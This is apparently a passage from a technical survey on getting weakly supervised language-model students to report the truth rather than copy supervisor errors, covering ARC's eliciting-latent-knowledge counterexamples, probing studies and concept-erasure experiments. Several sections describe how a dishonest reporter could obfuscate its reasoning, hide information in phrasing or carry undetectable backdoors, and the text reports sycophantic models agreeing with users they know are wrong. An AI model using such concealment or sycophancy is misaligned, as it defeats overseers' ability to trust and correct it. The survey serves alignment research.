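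In the usual test case, the predictor and the person both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables whose arrows show what depends on what. The human simulator only needs enough computation to work through the person's network, but the direct translator needs more as the predictor's network grows. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the translator has to work out which of them make up a diamond. The breaker can therefore make translation take as much computation as the argument requires by making the predictor larger.

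### Reporters that are no help in predicting people

A human simulator has to contain some description of how people reason. One family of contest entries tried to detect that description, by training a reporter that "isn't useful for figuring out what the human will believe". ARC lists three ways to measure this:

- Train an auxiliary model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's activations.
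- Find out how far one has to perturb the reporter before it predicts people's behavior well.
- Look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model that predicts people accurately.

The auxiliary model is an adversary on the representation, so gradient reversal is one way to implement that version. The other two versions examine the reporter's weights or its organization.

ARC's counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers as an ordinary one but computes them in a form that is hard to adapt to any other task. A toy version stores only two bits. Suppose a copying student works out the supervisor's answer S and a bit k that is unrelated to S or the truth, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters. The student stores k and a masked bit m, which equals S when k is 0 and the opposite of S when k is 1.

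| Supervisor's answer (S) | k | m |
|---|---|---|
| yes (1) | 0 | 1 |
| yes (1) | 1 | 0 |
| no (0) | 0 | 0 |
| no (0) | 1 | 1 |

If k is 1 half the time, both stored bits average 0.5 whatever the supervisor said, so the representation linearly guards S. This also holds among questions with the same true answer, so LEACE and TC-LEACE would both leave the representation unchanged. The student's upper layers can still recover S by flipping m whenever k is 1.

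A small neural network could learn to do the same, so this mask would defeat only a linear adversary. ARC's extreme case is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for rewriting programs. Given two programs of the same size and behavior, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. ARC noted that many people think such obfuscation is possible, and that an obfuscated reporter would be useless for almost anything except running it to get its answers. ARC added that simpler forms would defeat each of the concrete proposals.

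Obfuscation also defeats the perturbation measure. Turning the obfuscated reporter back into an unobfuscated model of people could be harder than training such a model from scratch, so the reporter would look no closer to a good human-predictor than an honest reporter does. A developer therefore can't tell from a good score on any of the three measures whether training has produced the honest reporter or the obfuscated one.

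These measures can also fail in the opposite direction when the student is made from a language model. ARC's proposals examine the reporter, a separate part attached to the predictor, but a fine-tuned language model has no such division. A truthful student may be able to predict what most people would say as soon as a prompt asks for it. Very little would then have to change to turn it into a human-predictor, so the penalty would apply to the truthful student as well.

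### Compressing what the predictor knows

Another family of entries changes what the reporter receives. A compressor shortens the predictor's state into a summary, from which the reporter must answer a large set of questions. Training either makes the summary as small as possible or penalizes the compressor when another model, the reconstructor, can work out from the summary what the camera showed. A reporter that can't tell what was on camera should have trouble guessing what a person watching the footage would believe, but it should still be able to answer honestly. ARC reserved prizes for proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had published so far. It gave prizes to entries of this kind, including one by Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, but only honorable mentions to the previous family.

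The new counterexample is a compressor that simulates the person itself:

1. It predicts which states of the world a person would consider possible after watching the video, and how likely each would seem.
2. It groups those states by the answers they imply to the set of questions.
3. It encodes the answers with the shortest possible code for that distribution.

An optimal code uses few bits for what is likely. If a person would be 99% sure that the diamond is safe and the camera is working, reporting this takes about 0.01 bits. Reporting a theft behind a fake screen, which the person gives a 1 in 1,000 chance, takes about 10 bits. Everything in the summary follows from the answers, so a reconstructor can't do better against it. But the answers reproduce the person's mistakes.

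The running example shows the same problem in a single question. A summary that holds only the truth takes 1 bit, as does one that holds only the supervisor's answer, while one that holds both takes 1.72 bits. Pressure for a small summary therefore removes one of the two, but it doesn't favor keeping the truth. Training on the weak labels favors keeping the supervisor's answer.

ARC doubts that this counterexample is computationally feasible. The most naive version enumerates every possible world, and even 30 yes/no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers. Approximations that take little computation exist in some settings, but ARC treats their existence as a further pessimistic assumption. It also concedes that compression seems to make it harder for a dishonest reporter to succeed. In practice, ARC expects the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate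 people in others.

### What each counterexample assumes

| Assumption | Obfuscated simulator | Simulating compressor |
|---|---|---|
| The training data doesn't penalize copying people's mistakes | needed | needed |
| Simulating people is cheaper than honest translation | needed, by more than the cost of obfuscation | needed, including the cost of the code |
| Undoing the obfuscation is harder than learning to predict people from scratch | needed | not needed |
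| A cheap approximation to the optimal code exists | not needed | needed |

The obfuscation argument depends mostly on relative costs. Let "cost" stand for whatever training tends to avoid, such as complexity or computing time. Without a penalty, and with labels that both reporters fit equally well, training prefers simulation whenever it costs less than translation. A severe penalty rules out the plain simulator, but the obfuscated one still wins if

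$$\text{simulation} + \text{obfuscation} < \text{translation}$$

Suppose simulation requires 100 units and obfuscation another 50. The penalty then changes the outcome only if translation requires between 100 and 150. Below 100, training would have found the direct translator anyway, and above 150 it finds the obfuscated simulator. Strengthening the penalty doesn't widen this range, but making obfuscation harder does, for example by using a more capable adversary.

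Mistakes in the labels further favor copying, because a student that copies them gets a lower loss, which can offset some of the disadvantage of obfuscation.

How often simulation takes less computation than translation is an open question. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter trained to answer quickly can save work by predicting what people will believe. But the predictor has already computed what is happening, and the direct translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to carry out a person's reasoning as well. Christiano and colleagues reply that this helps only if the training questions require difficult human reasoning, and they leave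 open whether someone could build a dataset of such questions.

The linear probes that Burns and colleagues trained on pretrained models are some evidence that translation can take little computation, at least on tasks that people find easy to define. They provide little evidence about a predictor whose concepts differ greatly from ours, which is the case the breaker describes.

### Would gradient descent find such a student?

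ARC's constructions prove that a dishonest student can have a low penalty, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee honesty. They don't show that ordinary training would produce such a student. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss from the current weights, so it may not reach one.

There is an obstacle to learning even the two-bit mask. If one coordinate gradually changes from S to m, then halfway through it is the average of the two, which is 0.5 on every question where k is 1, whatever the supervisor said. The student has then lost the supervisor's answer on half the questions, and its task loss has gone up. It can avoid this by building up m in a second coordinate while the first one fades, but the upper layers have to learn to use the mask at the same time. A more elaborate mask would need more parts to appear together. Elazar and Goldberg found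 that a fresh probe could read a property their adversary had missed, so training can end in an encoding that one adversary can't read. The worst case has a much stronger requirement, which is that no practical adversary can read the encoding.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a later ARC paper, uses proofs to study hidden behavior. It defines a game in which an attacker modifies a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost identically on other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the modified function with the trigger, and must tell which it received. If the functions are circuits about as expressive as neural networks, then under certain cryptographic assumptions the attacker can make the change undetectable to any defender with a realistic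 amount of computing time, even though the defender can inspect the whole circuit.

That attacker designs the circuit on purpose, whereas a student comes from training. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the paper, ARC calls it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything so precise. It considers looser forms of obfuscation much more plausible, since people already understand little of what happens inside trained networks. The attacker's construction uses a secret key, and a defender who had it could easily detect the change. The post suggests that a developer who records the whole training run may have something comparable.

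The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since built its plans around that idea. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a hoped-for process that would monitor training and detect structure as it enters the model, so that nobody has to decipher the finished network. This is still a research program, and it has critics. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher explains how working there led to skepticism about it. The idea suggests testing a student for information about the supervisor throughout training as well as at the end, because a mask may still be incomplete during training.

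### When there is no truthful student to find

In obfuscation, an honest alternative exists but training doesn't select it. The Alignment Research Center's later post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a worse possibility, that no efficient procedure can tell a good outcome from one that only looks good.

Its example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a random smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). A supervisor who used this test would label 561 prime. A student that had learned only the Fermat test would agree, without hiding anything.

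If the Fermat test were the only efficient primality test, no penalty could produce a student that gets 561 right, because there would be no efficient procedure for gradient descent to learn. ARC concludes that the approaches in its original report would then be "complete non-starters". Better primality tests do exist, and ARC had no clear example of two distinct mechanisms known to be impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, ARC gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with the camera.

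In weak-to-strong training, a student might repeat a supervisor's error because it knows the truth but copies the error anyway, or because it can't work out the truth. Removing information about the supervisor can help only in the first case.

### What an adversary on outputs avoids

The obfuscated simulator computes its answers differently from the plain one but gives exactly the same answer to every question, so an adversary that receives only the student's output R and the truth Y penalizes both equally. In the running example, the penalty on the copying student is 0.72 bits however well it hides S internally. The student can lower the penalty only by changing some of its answers, or their probabilities, on the trusted questions.

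ARC was nevertheless more skeptical of penalties on behavior than of penalties on internals. In its contest rules, it held behavioral penalties to a higher standard and suggested that a solution probably has to "open up the black box". This is because nobody in ARC's setting can label the cases that would fool people, so a penalty on outputs can't separate the two reporters. A trusted set removes this obstacle for the kinds of error it covers.

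A student could still answer truthfully on questions that resemble the trusted set and copy the supervisor elsewhere. ARC's cost argument is weaker here, because such a student must work out the truth for the trusted questions, model the supervisor, and switch between the two. (A simulator of a more careful person, which ARC described elsewhere, would not need all of this.) The copying would also be common enough for a random check to find. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the remaining questions and the student copies every error, a check of 20 random ones has a 99% chance of including at least one copied error. However, the check requires correct answers to those 20 questions, which are difficult to get.

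Long answers leave more room to hide information than yes-or-no answers do. ARC raised this point against a different family of entries, which reward the reporter when its answers help another AI. The reporter could encode information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Contestants responded by stripping out differences in wording, asking questions with few possible answers, and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. An adversary on outputs could use the same restrictions. It also has an advantage, because its penalty discourages the student from putting supervisor information into its answers, while those entries rewarded the reporter for conveying as much as possible.

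Consistency checks can't establish facts that nothing else in the conversation depends on. ARC's simple example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, a question a developer can avoid by asking only about relevant things. It is harder to avoid asking whether someone has tampered with the camera. Once tampering is plausible, the video is no longer conclusive evidence of what happened, so a reporter can give a false account that fits everything people can check.

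## Probing studies: which supervisor concept to erase

An eraser or adversary learns from labeled examples, so the developer first must decide what to label. At least five properties could represent the supervisor: who gave the answer, what that person or model believes, the answer itself (S), whether the answer is wrong (E), and the cue that misled the supervisor, such as the length of a reply. Researchers have used probes to look for most of these in language models, usually for other purposes.

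### Who the supervisor is

If a student has only one supervisor, the supervisor's identity is the same for every example. A constant has zero covariance with every coordinate of the student's representation, so LEACE leaves the student unchanged. An adversary can always predict the supervisor correctly without using the representation, so it gives the student no training signal.

A supervisor's identity is worth erasing when several supervisors make different mistakes. Suppose three supervisors each misread a different kind of question, each kind makes up a fifth of the questions, and each supervisor labels a random third of them. A student with access to the labeler's identity can learn all three sets of errors and copy them. Without that information, it has two correct labels for every wrong one on each misread kind. Its best prediction then gives the correct answer a probability of two-thirds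 on those questions, so the answer it rates most likely is correct on every question. To erase identity, the developer needs only a record of who labeled each question. Erasure doesn't help if all three supervisors misread the same kind of question.

A model may still be able to identify crowd workers when the prompt leaves out their names. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT to predict who wrote each example in three language datasets, choosing among the five most productive workers and "other". On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, its F1 scores for those five workers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs, the scores were below 0.5.

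Adding the worker's ID to the input also raised accuracy on the task itself, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA wasn't statistically significant. When Geva and colleagues tested OpenBookQA models on questions written by workers who were absent from training, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split.

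These workers wrote both the questions and the answers, whereas a weak supervisor usually only labels questions. If the developer assigns questions to supervisors at random, a question contains no information about who labeled it, so erasing the supervisor's identity has no effect here either. If medical questions go to a doctor and legal ones to a lawyer, the topic reveals who labeled the question, and erasing identity also removes some information about the topic.

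A developer who erases names may also have to erase personal attributes. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) examined models fine-tuned to predict how individual people rate texts. Giving the models each rater's ID improved their predictions much more than giving them the rater's age, gender, race and education. The paper concludes that the models used unusual combinations of those attributes in place of the ID.

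### What the supervisor believes

A supervisor's label is often the only record of what they believe, but the label and the belief can differ. A rater might approve a reply for its politeness while knowing that it is wrong. Their belief is correct, so erasing it could remove the truth and leave the preference for politeness in place. To label beliefs separately, a developer has to ask supervisors about them or set up situations in which only one belief makes sense.

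*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used constructed stories. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains, labeled for whether it is true and whether Noor believes it.

They trained linear probes on each attention head of the language model Mistral-7B, the components that move information between positions in the text. The best probe for the facts was 97.8% accurate and the best for the character's belief was 78.3% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A four-way probe for both labels together reached 79.0%, against 25% for guessing. Probes on most heads did no better than chance on the character's belief. Nonlinear probes were more accurate overall, so a linear eraser would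 probably leave some information about the belief behind.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated the approach with models that process video and found many heads from which a linear probe could decode the protagonist's belief.

An eraser fitted on stated beliefs may not fully cover beliefs the model has to infer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) compared beliefs that the text asserts with beliefs that follow from what a character could see. For each kind, the researchers found an eight-dimensional subspace of the activations that controlled the model's answer. The two subspaces shared roughly three dimensions, and each controlled much of the other kind of belief. The test had only 72 items per model.

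Noor is a character in the prompt, but a student has to infer its supervisor's beliefs from training labels. Erasing all information about belief would also impair a truthful student somewhat, because it needs to represent people's mistakes to explain or correct them.

### Looking for beliefs without labels

A probe that needed no labels would avoid the cost of eliciting beliefs. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a probe of this kind, designed to find what a model knows. It takes two versions of each question, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and assigns them probabilities p₊ and p₋. Training minimizes

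$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second rewards confidence. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes/no feature of the question can satisfy both terms perfectly. If p₊ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and p₋ is the reverse, both terms are zero. The feature could be the truth, the supervisor's opinion, or anything else.

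They then tested which feature the probes find in practice. They added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to movie reviews and gave the reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive.

In another test, Alice never gave an opinion on the final question. The examples before it showed her answering correctly except when the text was about a company, where she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. For texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given. The simpler methods mostly predicted the correct answer.

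Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe in the first result may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt. Either way, a developer can't rely on an unsupervised probe to find the truth or the supervisor's belief, because the feature it finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

### Models that have learned someone's errors

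The models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* are closer to a weakly supervised student, because they learned systematic errors through fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a flawed rule when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. On reviews, his answer depends on whether the text contains any of 2,000 positive words.

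Linear probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly still gave the correct answer on Bob's, where the model's output was wrong. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe trained on Bob's labels and one trained on the truth. It recovered 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. These results come from middle layers. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's output.

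This is encouraging for erasure because it suggests that fine-tuning on errors can leave the truth in the representation. But these models also received correct labels, in Alice's prompts, so continuing to represent the truth helped them fit their training data. It may not help a student trained only on weak labels.

Probes trained on Bob's labels didn't simply follow the model's output in Alice's prompts either. Bob's rules depend on simple features, such as a positive word, that a truthful model would probably represent anyway. So a probe that can read the supervisor's answer from a student's activations doesn't show that the student copies that answer.

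### When belief and truth point the same way

Supervisors are usually right, so a direction that represents their beliefs in a typical sample will partly represent the truth. Suppose the supervisor believes its answers in the earlier example, where one coordinate of the representation holds the truth and the other holds the supervisor's answer. The average point for questions where the supervisor believes yes differs from the average for no by (0.6, 1). When the questions are grouped by their true answer instead, the difference is (1, 0.6). The cosine between these two directions is 0.88, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, even though the student stores the two properties separately.

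For a supervisor with accuracy a on balanced questions and equally common errors of both kinds, let r = 2a − 1. The cosine is then

$$\frac{2r}{1+r^2}$$

which is 0.38 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.99 at 95%. The better the supervisor, the harder its beliefs are to separate from the truth. The overlap matters for erasure because LEACE corrects points along the difference between the averages.

In this example the overlap comes entirely from the sample. If the developer gives each of the supervisor's 200 errors four times the weight of a correct answer, belief and truth become uncorrelated and the cosine falls to zero. Like conditioning on the truth, this reweighting requires a trusted set that contains the supervisor's errors. Zhu and colleagues built this balance into their stories, which include both characters who see the change and characters who don't.

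*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence that models can represent what people believe separately from what is true. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of a past era believed from statements that those people also considered false. Since both kinds of statement were false, their truth value gave the probe little help in telling them apart. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a probe for truth.

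*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that probes for truth probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. If everyone who labeled the statements shared a misconception, a probe trained on their labels would classify it as true.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied probes fitted only on examples where a model answers honestly, so its output always matches the truth. In deceptive contexts, these probes tracked the truth at middle layers but gave inverted readings at later layers. The paper therefore recommends fitting probes on both honest and deceptive examples.

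A supervisor who is always wrong on yes/no questions is no easier to study, because their belief is always the opposite of the truth. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and had the user claim to believe one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. With more than two options, a developer can also count the errors that the student didn't copy, which are wrong answers that differ from the supervisor's.

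*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* argues that models store beliefs and facts in the same place and separate them by how they route information. If a student works this way, a balanced sample won't stop an eraser from removing facts along with beliefs.

### Whether the supervisor is wrong

E looks like the most precise target, but the effect of removing it depends on how the student copies the supervisor. One student might work out the truth and reverse its answer wherever it expects the supervisor to err. Removing E could make this student truthful. Another might imitate the supervisor's reasoning directly, which doesn't require E. In the two-coordinate example, the average point is (0.5, 0.5) both where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong. E therefore has zero covariance with the representation, and LEACE would change nothing, even though one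 of the coordinates is the supervisor's answer.

Erasing E can also make copying worse. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. In 12 models from five developers, the same small set of attention heads carried a "this statement is wrong" signal, both when the model judged an isolated claim and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed (69% to 70%). The signal seems to help at least this model disagree with the user.

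Silencing a head is a cruder intervention than LEACE because it removes everything the head carries. Also, the user's mistake was in the prompt, whereas a student in weak-to-strong training answers without seeing the supervisor's label. Still, a truthful student could use the same kind of signal to reject an answer that its supervisor would accept.

There may also be more than one direction for giving in to someone's error. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated cases where a model accepts a user's false claim from cases where it adopts a user's opinion. Each dataset had 500 examples of giving in and 500 of holding firm, with the average length balanced so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting longer conversations. The AUROC values were:

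| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on false claims | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | False claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False claims | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The two kinds look similar in Gemma but mostly separate in Llama. An eraser fitted on one kind of supervisor error could therefore miss another, and a developer would have to check this for each model.

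### The cue that misleads the supervisor

A developer who knows what misleads the supervisor can often label it without knowing any true answers. If raters favor long replies, a word count is enough. Erasing the cue does little harm when the truth doesn't depend on it. For example, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" used CCS probes on statements ending in a positive or negative answer, and applied LEACE to erase information about which answer ended each statement. Every question appeared with both endings, so the erasure should not have removed anything about the question itself.

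Most cues also carry some information about the correct answer. Long replies, for example, may be more complete, so erasing length could remove some information about quality. In another of the quirky datasets, Bob decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never", which a truthful student also needs.

In the vault example, the developer could erase from the student either what the camera shows or the fact that someone has tampered with it. The camera image persuades the supervisor, but it is also good evidence whenever the camera works. The tampering makes the image misleading, and a truthful student has to know about it to report that the diamond is gone. Erasing that knowledge would leave the student as easy to fool as its supervisor. It is better to erase the evidence that the supervisor relies on too heavily, here the camera image,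 but only if the student has other evidence to use instead.

Erasing a cue does not help if something else misled the supervisor. It can also fail if the student can reconstruct the cue, for example by estimating a reply's length from the number of topics it covers.

### Does the student use what a probe can read?

High probe accuracy shows that a property is present in the representation, but the student's answers may not depend on it. Zhu and colleagues checked by shifting the activations of selected heads along their probes' directions while the models answered questions about the stories. Each score is the percentage of answers that were correct:

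| Shift in Mistral-7B | Character has a true belief | Character has a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 |
| Toward "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 |
| Toward "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85 | 66 |

The direction for the character's belief had almost no effect by itself, even though probes could read that belief with 78.3% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal about the facts may have outweighed it. The combined direction had a large effect that was not always helpful. In DeepSeek-7B it raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions answered correctly rose only from 37% to 38%.

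The best direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing behavior. In the quirky models, reversing activations along the difference between class averages affected the output much more than reversing them along the directions found by logistic regression. Baez and colleagues note that in an earlier study of sycophancy, an activation probe's direction had only a limited effect on the model's behavior.

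Two further results give reason to doubt that a model uses whatever a probe can decode from it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found that models behaved more like the ideal reasoner when probes could better decode the choice that followed from their beliefs, but not when probes could better decode the beliefs themselves. Pandey fine-tuned two models against sycophancy and reduced it by 46% to 93%, but the probe results didn't change. A penalty that changes a model's behavior could therefore leave a probe as accurate as before.

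Models sometimes use what they represent about people. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) developed a compact representation of what a model has inferred about its user, which researchers can read, alter and write back. Changing the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request. This representation captures the model's beliefs about the user, not the user's own beliefs, but a student might use a similar representation of its supervisor's expertise.

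A developer can test a candidate direction before erasing it permanently. They remove the direction, run the student on trusted questions that the supervisor gets wrong, and count how many answers change from the supervisor's to the correct one. They repeat the test with random directions, and with questions that the supervisor gets right, where answers shouldn't change.

The test needs questions that the student is able to answer, because otherwise a wrong answer could reflect ignorance instead of copying the supervisor. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a screening step that would work here. It asks the model each question five times in its ordinary assistant role and discards questions where its answers don't match the truth. The developer would run this screen on the pretrained model before training it on weak labels.

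### Choosing a concept

With one supervisor and a trusted set that includes questions it got wrong, the safest default is to erase S among questions with the same true answer. A known cue takes less work to label and is a good choice when the truth doesn't depend on it. The supervisor's identity is only worth considering when there are several supervisors, and E is more useful for measuring copying than as a target for erasure.

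| Concept | Labels needed | What a truthful student could lose | When erasure does nothing | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who labeled each example | Topic or style that differs between supervisors | There is one supervisor, or all make the same errors | Several supervisors make different errors |
| Belief | Separate answers from the supervisor, or situations that determine the belief | The truth, and the ability to reason about people's mistakes | The student doesn't use the belief | The developer can elicit beliefs, including many false ones |
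| Label (S) | Weak labels, plus true answers for conditioning | The truth, unless the developer conditions on it | With conditioning, the trusted set contains no supervisor errors | The trusted set covers the errors that matter |
| Error (E) | True answers and weak labels | Features that make questions hard, and signals that an answer is wrong | The student imitates the supervisor without representing E | An intervention shows that the student uses E to copy |
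| Misleading cue | A way to detect the cue | Any part of the truth that depends on the cue | Another cue misled the supervisor, or the student can reconstruct this one | The cue is known and the truth doesn't depend on it |

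## Experiments on frozen representations: what closed-form erasure removes

The simplest way to test an eraser is to leave a trained model unchanged and edit only its representations. Researchers then train a new probe to detect the erased property and measure how well a classifier still does its original task. The papers that introduced INLP in 2020 and LEACE in 2023 reported the first experiments of this kind. They erased information about gender and grammar, not a supervisor's answers, from models that are small by current standards.

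### Gender in word vectors and biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe, which gives every word one fixed vector. They fitted it on the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women, and 7,500 neutral words. Before erasure, a linear classifier distinguished male from female words perfectly. After INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. The edit did no obvious harm to the words' meanings. On SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

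But a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the vectors with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so when one nonlinear probe fails, another may still succeed.

The second test used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's representations and retrained the final layer, accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They measured bias as the difference in how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of men and women in the same profession. The typical difference fell from 0.184 to 0.095. For a student that answers yes/no questions, the supervisor's answer takes the place of gender, and the corresponding difference is zero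 when the student's answers satisfy equalized odds.

LEACE did better on the same biographies. Belrose and colleagues report that accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gender difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the final layer on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158. Retraining one linear layer undid about two-thirds of the improvement, even though gender was still linearly guarded. This can happen because guarding equalizes the average representations of men and women overall, while the bias measure compares men and women within each profession. A developer who erases S from a student and then retrains its last layer should expect a similar effect.

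### Part of speech, erased from every layer

Belrose and colleagues also used concept scrubbing to remove part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, and measured how well the models still predicted text. The loss is in bits per byte, and lower is better. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is another linear eraser, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its frequency alone.

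| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model that ignores context. Erasing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the damage comes from which directions LEACE removed.

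Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part of speech. The SAL column is a reason for caution about the size of the effect. SAL and LEACE are both designed to give the same linear guarantee, so the difference between their results is damage that the guarantee doesn't require, and some of the damage from LEACE may also be unnecessary. Belrose and colleagues want to see tests on much narrower concepts. A supervisor's misreading of double negatives would be a narrow concept, unlike its answer to every question.

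They also erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, but linear probes predicted part of speech most accurately at earlier layers. A developer who erases S at the layer where a probe for it is most accurate may therefore be choosing the wrong layer.

### Why a linear guarantee leaves information behind

Suppose a student's representation has two coordinates and takes four equally common values. The supervisor labels (1, 1) and (−1, −1) "yes", and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) "no". This pattern is called XOR ("exclusive or").

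Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the supervisor's answer S is yes exactly when they have the same sign. Suppose also that the yes examples and the no examples both average (0, 0). The representation then linearly guards S, so LEACE changes nothing. A network with two hidden units can still recover S by computing the absolute value of the coordinates' sum, which is 2 for every yes and 0 for every no. The masked bit in ARC's obfuscated simulator follows the same pattern.

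It might seem that a purely linear final layer would be safe. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that this depends on how many answers the layer can give. With two possible answers, the layer splits the space with a single straight boundary, just as a linear probe does. Its answers therefore can't reveal much more about the erased property than a linear probe could find directly. (The proof covers a simplified kind of probe. A second version, based on accuracy, requires the two values of the property to be equally common.)

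The guarantee fails when there are four possible answers. In the XOR example, a linear layer followed by a softmax can identify a point's quadrant, which determines S.

They tested this on BERT's representations of the biographies, after erasing gender with a linear method called RLACE. Classifiers that chose between two professions leaked little about gender. They then trained classifiers only to reveal gender, with outputs that didn't have to correspond to professions. With four to eight outputs, these classifiers recovered almost all of the gender information. This proves that a leak is possible, but not that ordinary training on professions would produce one. Training on weak labels, however, rewards a student for predicting S, which is closer to the second experiment than to the first. Erasure gives some protection when the student answers yes or no through a linear layer, but not when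 it chooses among several options or among a language model's thousands of tokens.

### Erasers aimed at nonlinear probes

Several newer methods are designed to match more than the averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces L-EOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of representations as similar as possible across the concept's values. In the XOR example, a projection that keeps only the first coordinate sends both the yes points and the no points to 1 and −1. The two distributions are then identical, so no probe of any kind can recover S. The projection also removes anything else the student stored in the second coordinate.

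*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a trained network. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends covariance to nonlinear functions by summing the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the concept. In the XOR example, the product of the two coordinates is one such function of the representation. It averages 1 where the supervisor's label is yes and −1 where the label is no, so HSIC detects the dependence that ordinary covariance misses. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

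Earlier kernel methods map the representation into a large space of nonlinear features and erase linearly there. As Akbari and colleagues point out, a probe that is nonlinear in that larger space can still succeed. Obliviator instead alternates between two steps:

1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted concept, while keeping it high for the task label and the original representation.
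2. Find functions of the output that covary with the task but not with the concept, and use them as the input to the next encoder.

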